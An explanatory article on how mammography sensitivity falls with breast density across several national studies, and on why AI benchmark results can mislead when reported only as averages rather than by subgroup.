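# Mammography sensitivity by breast density, and whether AI performance should be reported by subgroup

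## Screening accuracy, breast density and subgroup scores

Mammography is an X-ray examination of the breast. Health services offer it every one to three years to women without symptoms, because finding breast cancer early reduces deaths from it. The test misses a much larger share of cancers in dense breasts, where glandular and fibrous tissue can hide a tumour because both appear white on the X-ray. *Mammography Study Reveals Limitations with DBT in Women with Extremely Dense Breasts* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 301,400 examinations in which mammography found 92.8% of the cancers in almost entirely fatty breasts and 61.8% of those in extremely dense ones.

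Published accuracy figures for mammography usually cover all women together, and in the United States they are in the high eighties in percentage terms. Mammography is less accurate for women with extremely dense breasts. Developers of AI systems also often publish a single score for the whole test set. If the accuracy of a mammogram can differ by thirty percentage points between two groups of women, the accuracy of an AI system may differ as much between two groups of users or cases, and a hospital choosing the system would want to know. Should developers therefore report performance by group, and for which groups? Mammography offers long experience to draw on, because US radiologists have graded breast density on a standard four-step scale since 1993 and registries have tracked the outcomes of millions of examinations.

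### How a screen is read and later judged

A US radiologist who reads a screening mammogram records a grade for breast density and, separately, an assessment of whether anything looks wrong. The American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) sets out a fixed list of options for the assessment. If it is "negative" or "benign", the woman returns to routine screening. "Incomplete" usually means she is recalled for more images. "Probably benign" leads to a check after about six months, and the two most serious assessments lead to a tissue sample.

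Judging whether the radiologist was right requires follow-up. In *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023) used records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of US registries that link mammograms to cancer records. They counted a screen as positive if the first assessment was anything other than negative or benign, then checked whether the woman was diagnosed with breast cancer within the next 12 months and before her next screen. A positive screen was a detected cancer if a diagnosis followed and a false alarm if none did. A negative screen followed by a diagnosis was a missed cancer.

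Their main figures are for tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds thin image slices from X-rays taken at several angles. It has largely replaced flat digital mammography in the United States. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Mammograms by Race/Ethnicity, 1996-2023* lists 336,970 tomosynthesis examinations for 2022 and 41,934 flat digital ones. The tomosynthesis results below are scaled down from 458,175 examinations to 1,000 women with one screen each, and rounded to whole women.

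| | Cancer within 12 months | No cancer within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Screen positive | 6 | 78 |
| Screen negative | 1 | 915 |
| All women | 7 | 993 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 6 of 7, or 87.4% before the counts are rounded. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 915 of 993, or 92.2%. The one woman in the lower left cell has an interval cancer, which is a cancer diagnosed after a negative screening test and before the next screening is due.

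Researchers estimate sensitivity from the women who have cancer, seven in every thousand screened, and specificity from the rest. An estimate of sensitivity therefore needs a very large number of screens, and even more when researchers divide the women by breast density. The 458,175 examinations included only 190 cancers in extremely dense breasts.

The length of follow-up also affects measured sensitivity. If a screen misses a tumour that is not diagnosed within 12 months, it counts as a correct all-clear. If a fast-growing tumour begins after the screen and is diagnosed within that period, the screen counts as a miss. *Assessing the Effect of Breast Density on Screening Performance*, a study of the programme in New South Wales, Australia, counted cancers for 24 months. *Breast density effect on the sensitivity of digital screening mammography*, a study of one British site, counted them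 for three years and found 409 screen-detected cancers and 205 interval cancers. That puts overall sensitivity at about two in three, well below the American figure. This does not necessarily mean that British radiologists are worse readers, because three years give far more time for cancers to surface, and sensitivity figures are hard to compare without their follow-up periods.

### The four density categories

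Breast density is the proportion of glandular and fibrous tissue, relative to fat, on a mammogram. The American College of Radiology divides it into four categories, a to d, in its Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), the reporting standard that US radiologists use. "Dense" means category c or d. The table gives each category's current wording and its share of screens in two sources. The US figures are age-adjusted and come from *Trends in Clinical Breast Density Assessment From the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium* (Sprague, Kerlikowske and colleagues, 2019). The British figures come from the single-site study above, in which software graded density.

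| Category | Official description | US tomosynthesis screens, 2014–2016 | British site, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Almost entirely fatty | 8.3% | 17.3% |
| b | Scattered areas of fibroglandular density | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| c | Heterogeneously dense, "which may obscure small masses" | 39.7% | 26.6% |
| d | Extremely dense, "which lowers the sensitivity of mammography" | 6.0% | 9.7% |

The sensitivities of 92.8% and 61.8% come from the two smallest groups. In the US data, about 86% of screens fall in the middle categories, where sensitivity differs less. Category d still includes many women. In *Prevalence of Mammographically Dense Breasts in the United States*, Sprague, Gangnon and colleagues (2014) estimated that 27.6 million American women aged 40 to 74 (43.3% of that age group) have dense breasts, 4.7 million of them in category d.

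Breast density is lower in older and heavier women. In the same estimate, 56.6% of women in their early forties had dense breasts, compared with 28.4% of women aged 85 and over. The share was 58.9% among women of normal weight and 25.0% among obese women. Density also varies widely between countries. Bae, Shin and colleagues (2014), in *Distribution of dense breasts using screening mammography in Korean women*, found dense breasts in 78% of 231,058 women screened in South Korea. Their participants were aged 30 and over, which raises the figure somewhat, but the gap is probably too wide for age alone to explain.

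Neither a woman nor a doctor examining her by hand can feel whether her breasts are dense. Only a radiologist looking at a mammogram can tell, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Dense Breasts*, and the answer depends partly on the radiologist. *Supplemental Screening for Breast Cancer in Women With Dense Breasts* (Melnikow, Fenton and colleagues, 2016) reviewed research on how consistently radiologists assign the four density categories. There is no gold standard for density, so the studies could measure only whether readers agreed, not who was correct. When the same radiologist read a woman's next mammogram, he or she assigned her to a different category about 23% of the time. A different radiologist did so about one time in three. Between 13% and 19% of women were reclassified from dense to not dense, or the reverse, from one screen to the next. Real changes in the breast probably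 explain only some of these differences.

The share of mammograms that individual radiologists rated as dense ranged from 6.3% to 84.5%, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds Wide Variation in Breast Density Assessments Among Radiologists*. The variation remained wide after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The instructions for assigning density categories have also changed. The 2003 edition of BI-RADS set the boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75% glandular tissue, with category a the least dense and category d the most. The December 2013 edition dropped the percentages and asked radiologists to judge masking, the hiding of a tumour by dense tissue that looks equally white on the X-ray. Under that rule, a mostly fatty breast with one dense patch could move up a category. The 2025 manual keeps the four categories and, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), directs more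 attention to the densest region of the breast. A 2019 analysis by Sprague and colleagues found that the share of 2D digital screening mammograms rated dense barely changed after the 2013 revision, from 46.3% to 46.5%. The categories are fairly stable across a population, though an individual woman's category is rather unstable.

Software removes the disagreement between readers, but its results depend on how scores are converted to categories. The programme in the Australian study scores each image from 1 to 10. The researchers took the highest score from each woman's images and used the manufacturer's recommended cut-offs to convert it to one of the four categories. Different cut-offs would have put some women in different categories.

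### Benchmark scores and subgroups

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, photographs to label or old mammograms with known outcomes. An evaluator runs the model on every item, checks each output against an answer key and reports the share that is correct. A model that answers 870 of 1,000 questions correctly scores 87%. Scoring a question set doesn't require the year-long wait that mammography does, because the answers exist before the test begins.

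Systems that look for a disease typically score each case by how suspicious it looks and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Radiologists have a similar, unwritten threshold. The middle half of the radiologists whom Onega and colleagues assessed on tomosynthesis recalled between 6.4% and 10.3% of the women they screened, and part of that spread presumably comes from different ideas of how suspicious a case must look to justify a recall.

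The 87% in the example and the 87.4% sensitivity of US tomosynthesis are both aggregate scores, each a single performance figure computed over all test cases together. A subgroup is a part of the test cases defined by a stated property of the person, the input or the setting. Disaggregated evaluation measures and reports a system's performance separately for each subgroup. According to *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021), several research efforts have uncovered performance differences this way, and designing such an evaluation involves a series of choices and trade-offs. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, call the method critical for assessing fairness but warn that uncritical use can mislead.

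Reporting results by subgroup is older than modern AI. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trial results by age, race and gender. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) cite this precedent in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, where they propose that every released model come with a one- or two-page document reporting its performance by relevant factors. They sort these factors into groups, instrumentation and environments. A slightly different division, by person, input and setting, works better for a comparison with mammography.

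Personal subgroups are defined by traits such as age, sex and ethnicity. Most public argument about unfair AI concerns these subgroups. They are also the hardest to label, because a photograph or a paragraph of text does not come labeled with its subject's ethnicity. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using labels people have chosen for themselves, or clearly marking labels as based on someone else's perception, and they note that collecting such data reduces privacy. They also want results for combinations of traits. Their example is a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it employed many women and many Black people. The women were White secretaries, and the Black employees were men in the factory. Similarly, an AI system can score well for women and for Black people while failing Black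 women.

Subgroups by input are based on properties of what the system receives, such as the language of a question, the sharpness of a photograph or the density of a breast on an X-ray. Evaluators, and later users at the moment of use, can usually identify the subgroup from the input itself, without asking anyone a personal question.

Subgroups by setting are defined by facts such as the hospital and the make of scanner. The people running the system already know these facts, but a test set from two hospitals contains no evidence about performance at a third hospital.

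Breast density is mainly a property of the input, in this case the image. It could also be classed as a property of the person, since the tissue is hers, it varies with her age and weight, and it raises her cancer risk independently of its effect on the image. But density lowers sensitivity through the image, because dense tissue and tumours both appear white and the tissue can obscure a tumour. The density grade comes from the same image, so the radiologist can know which sensitivity figure applies as soon as it is on the screen, while the woman cannot know before her first mammogram. In this respect, density is more like the language of a question or the blur in a photograph sent to an AI system than the ethnicity of the person who sent it.

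Subgroups defined by breast density overlap with those defined by age and nationality. About 13% of American women in their forties have extremely dense breasts, compared with about 3% of those in their seventies, and nearly four in five women in the Korean study had dense breasts. A test that performs worse on dense images therefore performs worse, on average, for younger women and for Korean women, even though neither age nor nationality appears in the X-ray.

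## How dense tissue hides tumours and how far sensitivity falls

To take a mammogram, a radiographer presses the breast flat and sends X-rays through it to a detector. The image is dark where many X-rays reach the detector and white where few do. Fat stops relatively few, so it looks dark, while glandular and fibrous tissue stops more and looks white. According to *Breast cancer screening in women with extremely dense breasts* (Mann, Athanasiou and colleagues, 2022), most cancers absorb X-rays about as strongly as this dense tissue, so they look white too.

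### Why the tumour disappears

The attenuation coefficient, μ, measures how strongly a material weakens an X-ray beam. It depends on the material's density and the atomic numbers of its elements. Vrbaški, Arana Peña and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of breast tissues in density and effective atomic number basis*, measured both properties in tissue from five mastectomies.

| Tissue | Density (g/cm³) | Effective atomic number |
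|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.90 | 5.94 |
| Fibrous and glandular | 0.96 | 7.03 |
| Tumour | 1.07 | 7.40 |

At the X-ray energies used in mammography, absorption rises steeply with atomic number, so the largest difference in brightness is between fat and everything else. Earlier measurements cited by Vrbaški and colleagues showed almost identical average attenuation in glandular tissue and nearby tumours. Their own method separates the two better, but it requires three-dimensional scans at several X-ray energies, whereas a standard mammogram provides one brightness value for each point.

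That value reflects everything the beam has crossed. If t is the thickness of each tissue along the beam, then:

total attenuation = μ(fat) × t(fat) + μ(gland) × t(gland) + μ(tumour) × t(tumour)

If a tumour one centimetre thick replaces one centimetre of surrounding tissue, the total X-ray attenuation changes by the difference between their attenuation coefficients. In fat this difference is large, so the tumour appears as a white spot on a dark background. In glandular tissue the difference is close to zero, so the tumour has almost no contrast.

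Overlapping tissue can also hide tumours, because a mammogram is a flat image that does not show depth. The glandular tissue above and below a tumour varies in thickness from place to place, and an extra centimetre of gland brightens the image about as much as a centimetre of tumour in fat. Even a tumour surrounded by fat may therefore look like one of many white patches.

Overlapping normal tissue can also resemble a tumour and cause false alarms. Wanders, Holland and colleagues (2016), in *Volumetric breast density affects performance of digital screening mammography*, examined 111,898 Dutch screens and found 11.2 false alarms per 1,000 screens in category a and 23.8 in category d. Radiologists in the Dutch programme recalled women with dense breasts more often but also missed a larger share of their cancers.

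Some cancers contain specks of calcium, which show up fairly well whatever the surrounding tissue. These specks are common in cancers in situ, which have not spread beyond the place where they began. In the Dutch data, 89.4% of in situ tumours had them. When Wanders and colleagues counted only invasive tumours, sensitivity fell slightly in category a, from 85.7% to 83.3%, and much more in category d, from 61.0% to about 51%. Mammography thus misses about half of the invasive cancers in extremely dense breasts, and much of what it does find there is early disease made visible by calcium.

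### Density also raises the risk of cancer

Women with dense breasts also develop more cancers. Mann and colleagues put the risk for women with extremely dense breasts at about twice the average, and at four to six times that of women with almost entirely fatty breasts. Lynge, Vejborg and colleagues (2019) found a smaller difference in Denmark, where women in category d were 2.0 times as likely as women in category a to be diagnosed with cancer within two years (*Mammographic Density and Screening Sensitivity, Breast Cancer Incidence and Associated Risk Factors*). The comparison group may explain part of the disagreement, because Danish radiologists put 28% of women in the lowest category and American radiologists about 9%.

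The number of missed cancers depends on both risk and masking, but higher risk does not by itself lower sensitivity, which is the share of cancers that mammography finds. In the 301,400 tomosynthesis screens that Hall describes, radiologists missed 0.3 cancers per 1,000 screens in category a and 2.3 in category d. They detected 3.4 and 3.7 per 1,000, according to Allegretto in *DBT's performance suffers when imaging extremely dense breasts*. Adding missed and detected cancers gives totals of 3.7 and 6.0 per 1,000. Cancer was therefore about 1.6 times as common in the densest breasts, but missed cancers were nearly eight times as common, so most of the difference in missed cancers comes from lower sensitivity.

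In *Automated and Clinical Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System Density Measures*, Kerlikowske, Scott and colleagues (2018) compared 1,960 women who had invasive breast cancer with 4,409 similar women who did not. Women whom software placed in category d had 1.43 times the odds of a screen-detected cancer and 5.65 times the odds of an interval cancer, compared with women in category b. If density only made cancer more common, without also hiding tumours, both odds would have risen by a similar factor.

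Masking is one explanation for the excess of interval cancers. Another, given by Kerlikowske and colleagues, is that tumours may grow faster in dense tissue, so more begin after a correct negative mammogram and are found before the next screen.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) helps to separate the two explanations because it does not depend on X-ray absorption. Mann and colleagues describe DENSE, a Dutch randomised trial of women with extremely dense breasts and a normal mammogram. MRI found cancer in 16.5 of every 1,000 women scanned. These tumours were already present when the women had their normal mammograms, so later growth cannot explain them. Interval cancers appeared in 0.8 per 1,000 of the women who had MRI, compared with 5.0 per 1,000 in the control group. This is strong evidence that masking accounts for most interval cancers in women with extremely dense breasts. MRI also found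 about three times as many cancers as would have been diagnosed before the next screen, so some must have been growing slowly.

### One-year figures from the United States

*Individual and combined effects of age, breast density, and hormone replacement therapy* (Carney et al., 2003) is an early large study from the time of film mammography. It used seven regional registries covering 329,495 women aged 40 to 89, who had 463,372 screens between 1996 and 1998. Of these women, 2,223 had breast cancer. Follow-up lasted one year or until the next mammogram (Sadovsky, 2003, *Factors Affecting Accuracy of Mammography Screening*). After adjustment for other factors, sensitivity was 87.0% in almost entirely fatty breasts and 62.9% in extremely dense ones. Specificity fell too, from 96.9% to 89.1%.

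Carney and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose with age, from 68.6% in women aged 40–44 to 83.3% in women aged 80–89. Hormone replacement therapy did not independently predict accuracy, and they concluded that it probably affects accuracy by making breasts denser.

Kerlikowske's study covered digital mammograms from the San Francisco Mammography Registry and the Mayo Clinic between 2006 and 2014. It counted invasive cancers within 12 months of a screen. With radiologists' density grades, sensitivity was 92% in category a, 90% in b, 78% in c and 64% in d. With software grades, it was 93%, 90%, 82% and 63%. For both methods, sensitivity fell only slightly from a to b and fell most from c to d. The density grades came from mammograms taken more than six months and up to five years before diagnosis, so the tumours, which also appear white, are unlikely to have influenced the grades much.

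Digital mammography had not eliminated the loss of sensitivity in dense breasts, and tomosynthesis seemed better suited to do so. Its slices are about a millimetre thick and, in the words of *Unmasking Malignancy in Dense Breast Tissue*, let the radiologist "peel back" the overlapping layers. This reduces the problem of overlap, but tumour and gland still attenuate X-rays similarly, so a tumour surrounded by glandular tissue in the same slice has little contrast.

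The results fit that account. Ariel Kniss and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital analysed the 301,400 screens mentioned above, which came from 111,143 women at a single centre between 2013 and 2019. Sensitivity was 92.8% in category a, 90.1% in b, 81% in c and 61.8% in d. Across the three studies, from film to tomosynthesis, sensitivity in extremely dense breasts stayed between about 62% and 64%. However, the studies differ in their patients and methods, so they do not show how tomosynthesis would have performed in the same women.

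Direct comparisons of tomosynthesis with flat digital mammography give mixed results. *Italian guidelines for the use of digital breast tomosynthesis* cites the TOSYMA trial, in which tomosynthesis found 5.8 more invasive cancers per 1,000 women in category d. A large US study by Kathryn Lowry and colleagues, summarised in Physician's Weekly, found better detection and fewer recalls in most women but no such benefit in those with extremely dense breasts. Finding more cancers does not prove that fewer remain hidden, and Mann and colleagues found only limited evidence that tomosynthesis reduces interval cancers in dense breasts.

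### Longer follow-up lowers the figures

All the sensitivities in the previous section are based on one year of follow-up. European and Australian programmes screen women every two or three years and usually count interval cancers for the whole time between screens. Longer follow-up can add missed cancers to the count but not screen-detected ones, so it can only lower measured sensitivity.

The Dutch study followed women aged 50 to 75 for two years after screening at one unit in Utrecht. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and software graded density. Sensitivity was 85.7% in category a and 61.0% in category d.

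von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity of screening mammography by density and texture*, also counted cancers for two years. They studied 54,997 women in the Copenhagen region, with radiologists grading density, and found a fall from 78% to 47%. The lower figure rests on only 36 cancers, of which screening found 17, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 65%. The much larger Australian study, with 564,681 women and 4,758 cancers, found a similar drop from 88.2% to 52.8% over two years.

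The longest follow-up comes from Britain, where the programme invites women every three years. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* (Kilburn-Toppin, Rothwell and colleagues, 2026) covered 55,010 women at one site and counted interval cancers for up to 40 months. Over a full screening round, sensitivity was 82% in category a (64 screen-detected and 14 interval cancers) and 43% in category d, the extremely dense breasts (52 screen-detected and 69 interval cancers).

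An earlier British cohort from the same research group, with partly overlapping years, gave 75.0% and 51.3%. These figures look rather different, but the extreme categories contain few cancers. The confidence interval around the 43% is roughly 35% to 52%, so chance could explain much of the difference.

The table compares the studies from the digital era. Percentages for the 2026 British cohort are calculated from its counts.

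| Study | Density graded by | Follow-up | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerlikowske and colleagues, US | Radiologists | 1 year | 92% | 90% | 78% | 64% |
| Kerlikowske and colleagues, US | Software | 1 year | 93% | 90% | 82% | 63% |
| Kniss and colleagues, US, in Hall | Radiologists | 1 year | 92.8% | 90.1% | 81% | 61.8% |
| Wanders and colleagues, Netherlands | Software | 2 years | 85.7% | 77.6% | 69.5% | 61.0% |
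| *Assessing the Effect of Breast Density on Screening Performance*, Australia | Software | 2 years | 88.2% | 83.1% | 73.7% | 52.8% |
| von Euler-Chelpin and colleagues, Denmark | Radiologists | 2 years | 78% | 75% | 69% | 47% |
| *Breast density effect on the sensitivity of digital screening mammography*, UK | Software | Up to 40 months | 75.0% | 73.5% | 59.8% | 51.3% |
| Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues, UK | Software | Up to 40 months | 82% | 77% | 54% | 43% |

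The commonly quoted sensitivities of mammography, about 90% in fatty breasts (category a) and about 60% in extremely dense ones (category d), are therefore one-year figures from US screening. Over two years, sensitivity is about 78–88% in category a and 47–61% in category d. Over three years, it is about 75–82% and 43–51%.

Comparing countries cannot isolate the effect of follow-up length, because they differ in other ways too. The Dutch and British studies also report when the interval cancers appeared, so sensitivity can be recalculated for the same women over shorter periods.

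| Women and follow-up | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, 1 year | 96% | 89% | 85% | 70% |
| Dutch, 2 years | 86% | 78% | 70% | 61% |
| British, 1 year | 96% | 91% | 89% | 80% |
| British, 2 years | 89% | 85% | 71% | 60% |
| British, up to 40 months | 82% | 77% | 54% | 43% |

For the same British women and the same mammograms, sensitivity in category d falls from 80% after one year to 43% by the end of the round. After two years, the Dutch and British figures are close in every category except b.

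In the British data, the gap between the categories grows from about 16 percentage points after one year to 39 by the end. In the Dutch data it stays at about 25 points, because two-thirds of the interval cancers in category d appeared in the first year. This difference may be due to small numbers, since the one-year figures for category d are based on 13 British interval cancers and about 26 Dutch ones.

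Counting cancers over a longer period after screening also includes more tumours that had not yet formed at the time of the mammogram. When reviewers in the British study re-examined the earlier mammograms, they found no sign of cancer in about 87% of the invasive interval cancers they could classify. Some of these tumours were hidden and others had not yet formed, but the images cannot show which. About 72% of the cancers with no visible sign were in dense breasts, compared with 41% of those that reviewers could see in hindsight and a more careful reader might have caught.

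One-year sensitivity better reflects how well the mammogram itself performs, while sensitivity over a full screening round better reflects the performance of the programme. A woman deciding how far to trust an all-clear until her next appointment needs the figure for her own screening interval.

Even when follow-up is equal, radiologists work differently. According to von Euler-Chelpin and colleagues, American radiologists recalled about 5 in 100 cancer-free women in category a and about 10 in 100 in the other categories, whereas Danish radiologists recalled 1 in 100 in category a and 2 to 3 in 100 in the others. Recalling more women catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. The interval between screens matters too, because tumours accumulate while women wait. That probably helps explain why one-year sensitivity in category d is 80% in the British data and only about 63% in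 the United States.

First screens in the Australian study show a similar effect. Among women in their fifties with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 76.2% at a first screen and 52.9% at later ones. Radiologists recalled 8.5% of these women at a first screen and 3.2% at later ones. A first screen also picks up tumours that have been growing for years.

In all these studies, a missed cancer is counted only if it is diagnosed later. In a trial described by Mann and colleagues, 1,444 women with dense breasts instead had both tomosynthesis and a short MRI scan, and different readers judged each without seeing the other. Tomosynthesis found 9 of the 23 cancers (39.1%) and MRI found 22 (95.7%). The sensitivity of 39.1% is far below the US figures for categories c and d because the count includes tumours that would not have caused symptoms within a year, some of which might never have caused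 any. With only 23 cancers the estimate is imprecise, but it shows how much measured sensitivity depends on how thoroughly researchers look for missed cancers.

### How reliable the categories are

Every figure above also depends on assigning women to the right density category. As the previous section described, radiologists often change a woman's category from one mammogram to the next. Some of those changes could reflect real changes in the breast, but radiologists' grades also vary when they read the same images twice. In *Comparing Visually Assessed BI-RADS Breast Density and Automated Volumetric Breast Density Software*, three radiologists each graded 250 examinations twice. They chose the same category both times in 62.8% to 84.8% of cases, depending on the radiologist. They were more consistent about whether the breast was dense, giving the same answer in 86.4% to 95.6% of cases.

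Errors of this kind tend to make the measured gap too small. If radiologists place some category c women in d, the d group will include women whose tumours are easier to see, and its sensitivity will look better than it should. Likewise, placing category b women in a will make sensitivity in a look worse. One study that Wanders and colleagues cite is consistent with this: sensitivity fell from 95% in category a to 65% in d when software graded density, but from 82% to 66% when radiologists did. However, Kerlikowske's larger study found nearly the same gap with both methods, so the distortion may be modest in practice.

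The Dutch and British studies and Kerlikowske's used Volpara software to grade density. It estimates the amount of dense tissue at each pixel from the thickness of the compressed breast and the X-ray attenuation. It then divides the total dense volume by the volume of the whole breast and converts the percentage to a category. Its grades are more consistent from one examination to the next than those of human readers.

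Software that grades density consistently may still differ from radiologists. In a Swedish screening trial, *Measuring mammographic density* found that radiologists agreed with one another on 80.9% of examinations, while software agreed with them on only 57.1%. Among the women without cancer in Kerlikowske's San Francisco data, radiologists placed 10.6% in category d and the software placed 19.9%. Sensitivity in that category was still nearly identical whichever method assigned it. The two methods describe the overall pattern equally well but would give many women different density grades.

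The category boundaries also vary. The Dutch study set the upper limit of category a at 4.5% dense tissue and averaged the measurements from both breasts. The British studies set it at 3.5% and used the denser breast. A woman with 4% dense tissue in both breasts would be in category a in the Dutch study and category b in the British ones, so rows with the same label in the table above are not strictly comparable. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* reports that European programmes still need standard calibration and consistent thresholds before automated grades can guide screening.

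Sensitivity would vary within each density category even if density were measured perfectly, because masking also depends on how the tissue is arranged. von Euler-Chelpin and colleagues used a neural network to score the texture of each mammogram and divided the women into four equal groups by score. In category b, which does not count as dense, sensitivity was 67% in the highest texture group, against 75% for the whole category. In category c, it was 61% in the highest group and 77% in the group just below. The confidence intervals are wide, but the results suggest that some women graded "not dense" have about the same chance of a missed cancer as women with dense breasts.

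## How an average hides a weak subgroup

The overall sensitivity of mammography is the average of its sensitivity in each density category, weighted by the share of cancers that occur there. Few cancers occur in extremely dense breasts, so even very low sensitivity in that category hardly changes the overall figure.

### The weighted average

Let s be the sensitivity in a density category and w the category's share of all cancers. Then:

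overall sensitivity = w(a) × s(a) + w(b) × s(b) + w(c) × s(c) + w(d) × s(d)

The weights are shares of the cancers, not of the women, because sensitivity is measured only in women with cancer. For specificity, the weights are shares of the women without cancer. A group's share of the cancers can differ from its share of the women when some groups have a higher risk than others. In the tomosynthesis data of Onega and colleagues, women in their forties had 22.0% of the screens but only 13.6% of the cancers, while women in their seventies had 14.2% of the screens and 22.6% of the cancers. Overall sensitivity therefore gives more weight to older women, whose breasts are less dense on average, than their share of the screens would.

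Kniss and colleagues analysed 301,400 screens. Hall reports how many cancers were missed per 1,000 of these screens in each density category, and Allegretto reports how many were detected. The table applies those rates to 100,000 screens with the same mix of breast density. The results are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

| Category | Screens | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Sensitivity | Share of all cancers | Share of missed cancers |
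|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8,800 | 30 | 3 | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| b | 50,500 | 283 | 30 | 90% | 52% | 35% |
| c | 36,900 | 192 | 44 | 81% | 39% | 52% |
| d | 3,800 | 14 | 9 | 62% | 4% | 10% |
| All | 100,000 | 519 | 86 | 86% | 100% | 100% |

The average of 86% is close to the figures for categories b and c, which together contain about nine in ten of the cancers. Category d contains fewer than one in twenty-five. Overall sensitivity would have been 83.5%, only about two percentage points lower, if radiologists had found no cancers in category d, and 87.2% if they had found all of them. Someone who sees only the average could not confidently tell these situations apart, since the 95% confidence interval around Onega's national figure runs from 85.2% to 89.4%.

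Category d has the lowest sensitivity but accounts for only about a tenth of missed cancers. Category c accounts for about half, because it has almost ten times as many screens as category d. Raising sensitivity in category c to the level of category b would find about 21 more cancers per 100,000 screens. Raising category d to the same level would find six or seven more, although the increase in percentage points would have to be three times as large.

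A woman's chance of a missed cancer is still highest in category d, at 2.3 per 1,000 screens compared with 1.2 in category c. A health service that wants to reduce the total number of missed cancers would look mainly at category c, while one that wants to help the women at greatest risk of a miss would start with category d. Both would need figures for each category, because the average doesn't show where misses are most numerous or most likely.

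### Better in both groups and worse overall

Averages can also put two clinics in the wrong order. Suppose clinics P and Q each screen a group of women with 1,000 cancers in total. Clinic Q finds a larger share of the cancers in both dense and non-dense breasts, but more of its cancers are in dense breasts.

| | Clinic P: cancers | Clinic P: found | Clinic Q: cancers | Clinic Q: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
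| Non-dense breasts | 800 | 720 (90%) | 400 | 368 (92%) |
| Dense breasts | 200 | 150 (75%) | 600 | 468 (78%) |
| All | 1,000 | 870 (87%) | 1,000 | 836 (83.6%) |

Clinic P has the higher overall sensitivity, even though any woman would do better at clinic Q, because the clinics differ in case mix, the proportions of easier and harder cases. With clinic P's case mix, clinic Q would find 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 78% = 89.2% of its cancers. Its better reading would therefore put it 2.2 points above clinic P's 87%, but its harder cases lower its sensitivity by 5.6 points to 83.6%, leaving it 3.4 points behind.

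A reversal requires the two clinics' case mixes to differ enough to outweigh the better clinic's lead. Two clinics in one city probably wouldn't differ this much, but clinics in two countries might, since dense breasts are much more common in South Korea than in the United States.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. According to *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025), Pearson mentioned similar effects in 1899 and Yule in 1903, Edward Simpson described the paradox in 1951, and Blyth named it in 1972. In a COVID-19 example from Scientific American, the disease was almost twice as deadly in Italy as in China overall, yet people in every age group were more likely to survive in Italy. The usual explanation is that the recorded Italian patients were much older.

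### Averages in AI evaluation

Task type can affect an AI system's results as much as breast density affects a radiologist's. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined pull requests, or proposed changes to software projects, made by AI agents. Project maintainers accepted 82.1% of the changes to documentation but only 66.1% of the new features. Within most task types, acceptance rates differed less between agents than they did between task types.

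Suppose two AI models take a coding benchmark made up of documentation tasks and feature tasks, but their developers run them on different selections of those tasks. Model X solves 82% of its documentation tasks and 66% of its feature tasks, and 80% of its tasks are documentation. Model Y solves 85% and 70%, but only 30% of its tasks are documentation. Model X scores 78.8% overall and model Y scores 74.5%, although model Y is better at both kinds of task.

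This reversal cannot occur in a simple percentage of tasks solved if both models attempt every task, because their case mix is then identical. It can still occur with measures whose weights depend on a model's own output. For example, the share of flagged mammograms that turn out to show cancer weights each density category by how many mammograms the model flags there. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) warns that a language model can look better when researchers average a measure over individual samples and worse when they calculate the same measure on the whole data set.

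Published comparisons do not always test every system on the same tasks. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined public results for AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of web tasks, one of four agents had no runs in the group of tasks that depend on images, so its raw average covered a different mix of tasks from the others'. When Huang gave equal weight to the three groups that all the agents had attempted, every agent's score fell, by up to 5.1 points, but their order stayed the same.

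Even when all systems attempt the same tasks, their ranking can depend on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from 12 projects, and some projects supply many more problems than others. Two systems tied for first place by solving 79.2% of the problems. When Huang weighted the projects equally, a system that had solved 78.8% took the lead, and one submission's score changed by 12 points. This is weak evidence that the new leader is better, because 39 of the 45 comparisons among the top ten were too close to settle. The change does show that the original ranking applies to one mix of projects, and a company whose code resembles only one of those projects would need a different average.

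Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, tried to measure how well an average represents its parts. They tested 36 open models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and grouped questions that a model responded to in similar ways. They then computed a score from 0 to 1, called Harmony, which is high when accuracy is similar across groups and no group dominates. To see whether the mix of questions affected accuracy, they removed near-duplicates from overrepresented groups. Accuracy changed little on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but changed substantially on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research.

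They also followed two versions of the OLMo 2 model through training. After an early dip, performance became steadily more even across groups while average accuracy changed only slightly, so a developer watching only the average would have missed most of the change. Harmony has a similar limitation, since a low value indicates that the average is unrepresentative but not which group is weak. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend using it alongside results by subgroup, not instead of them.

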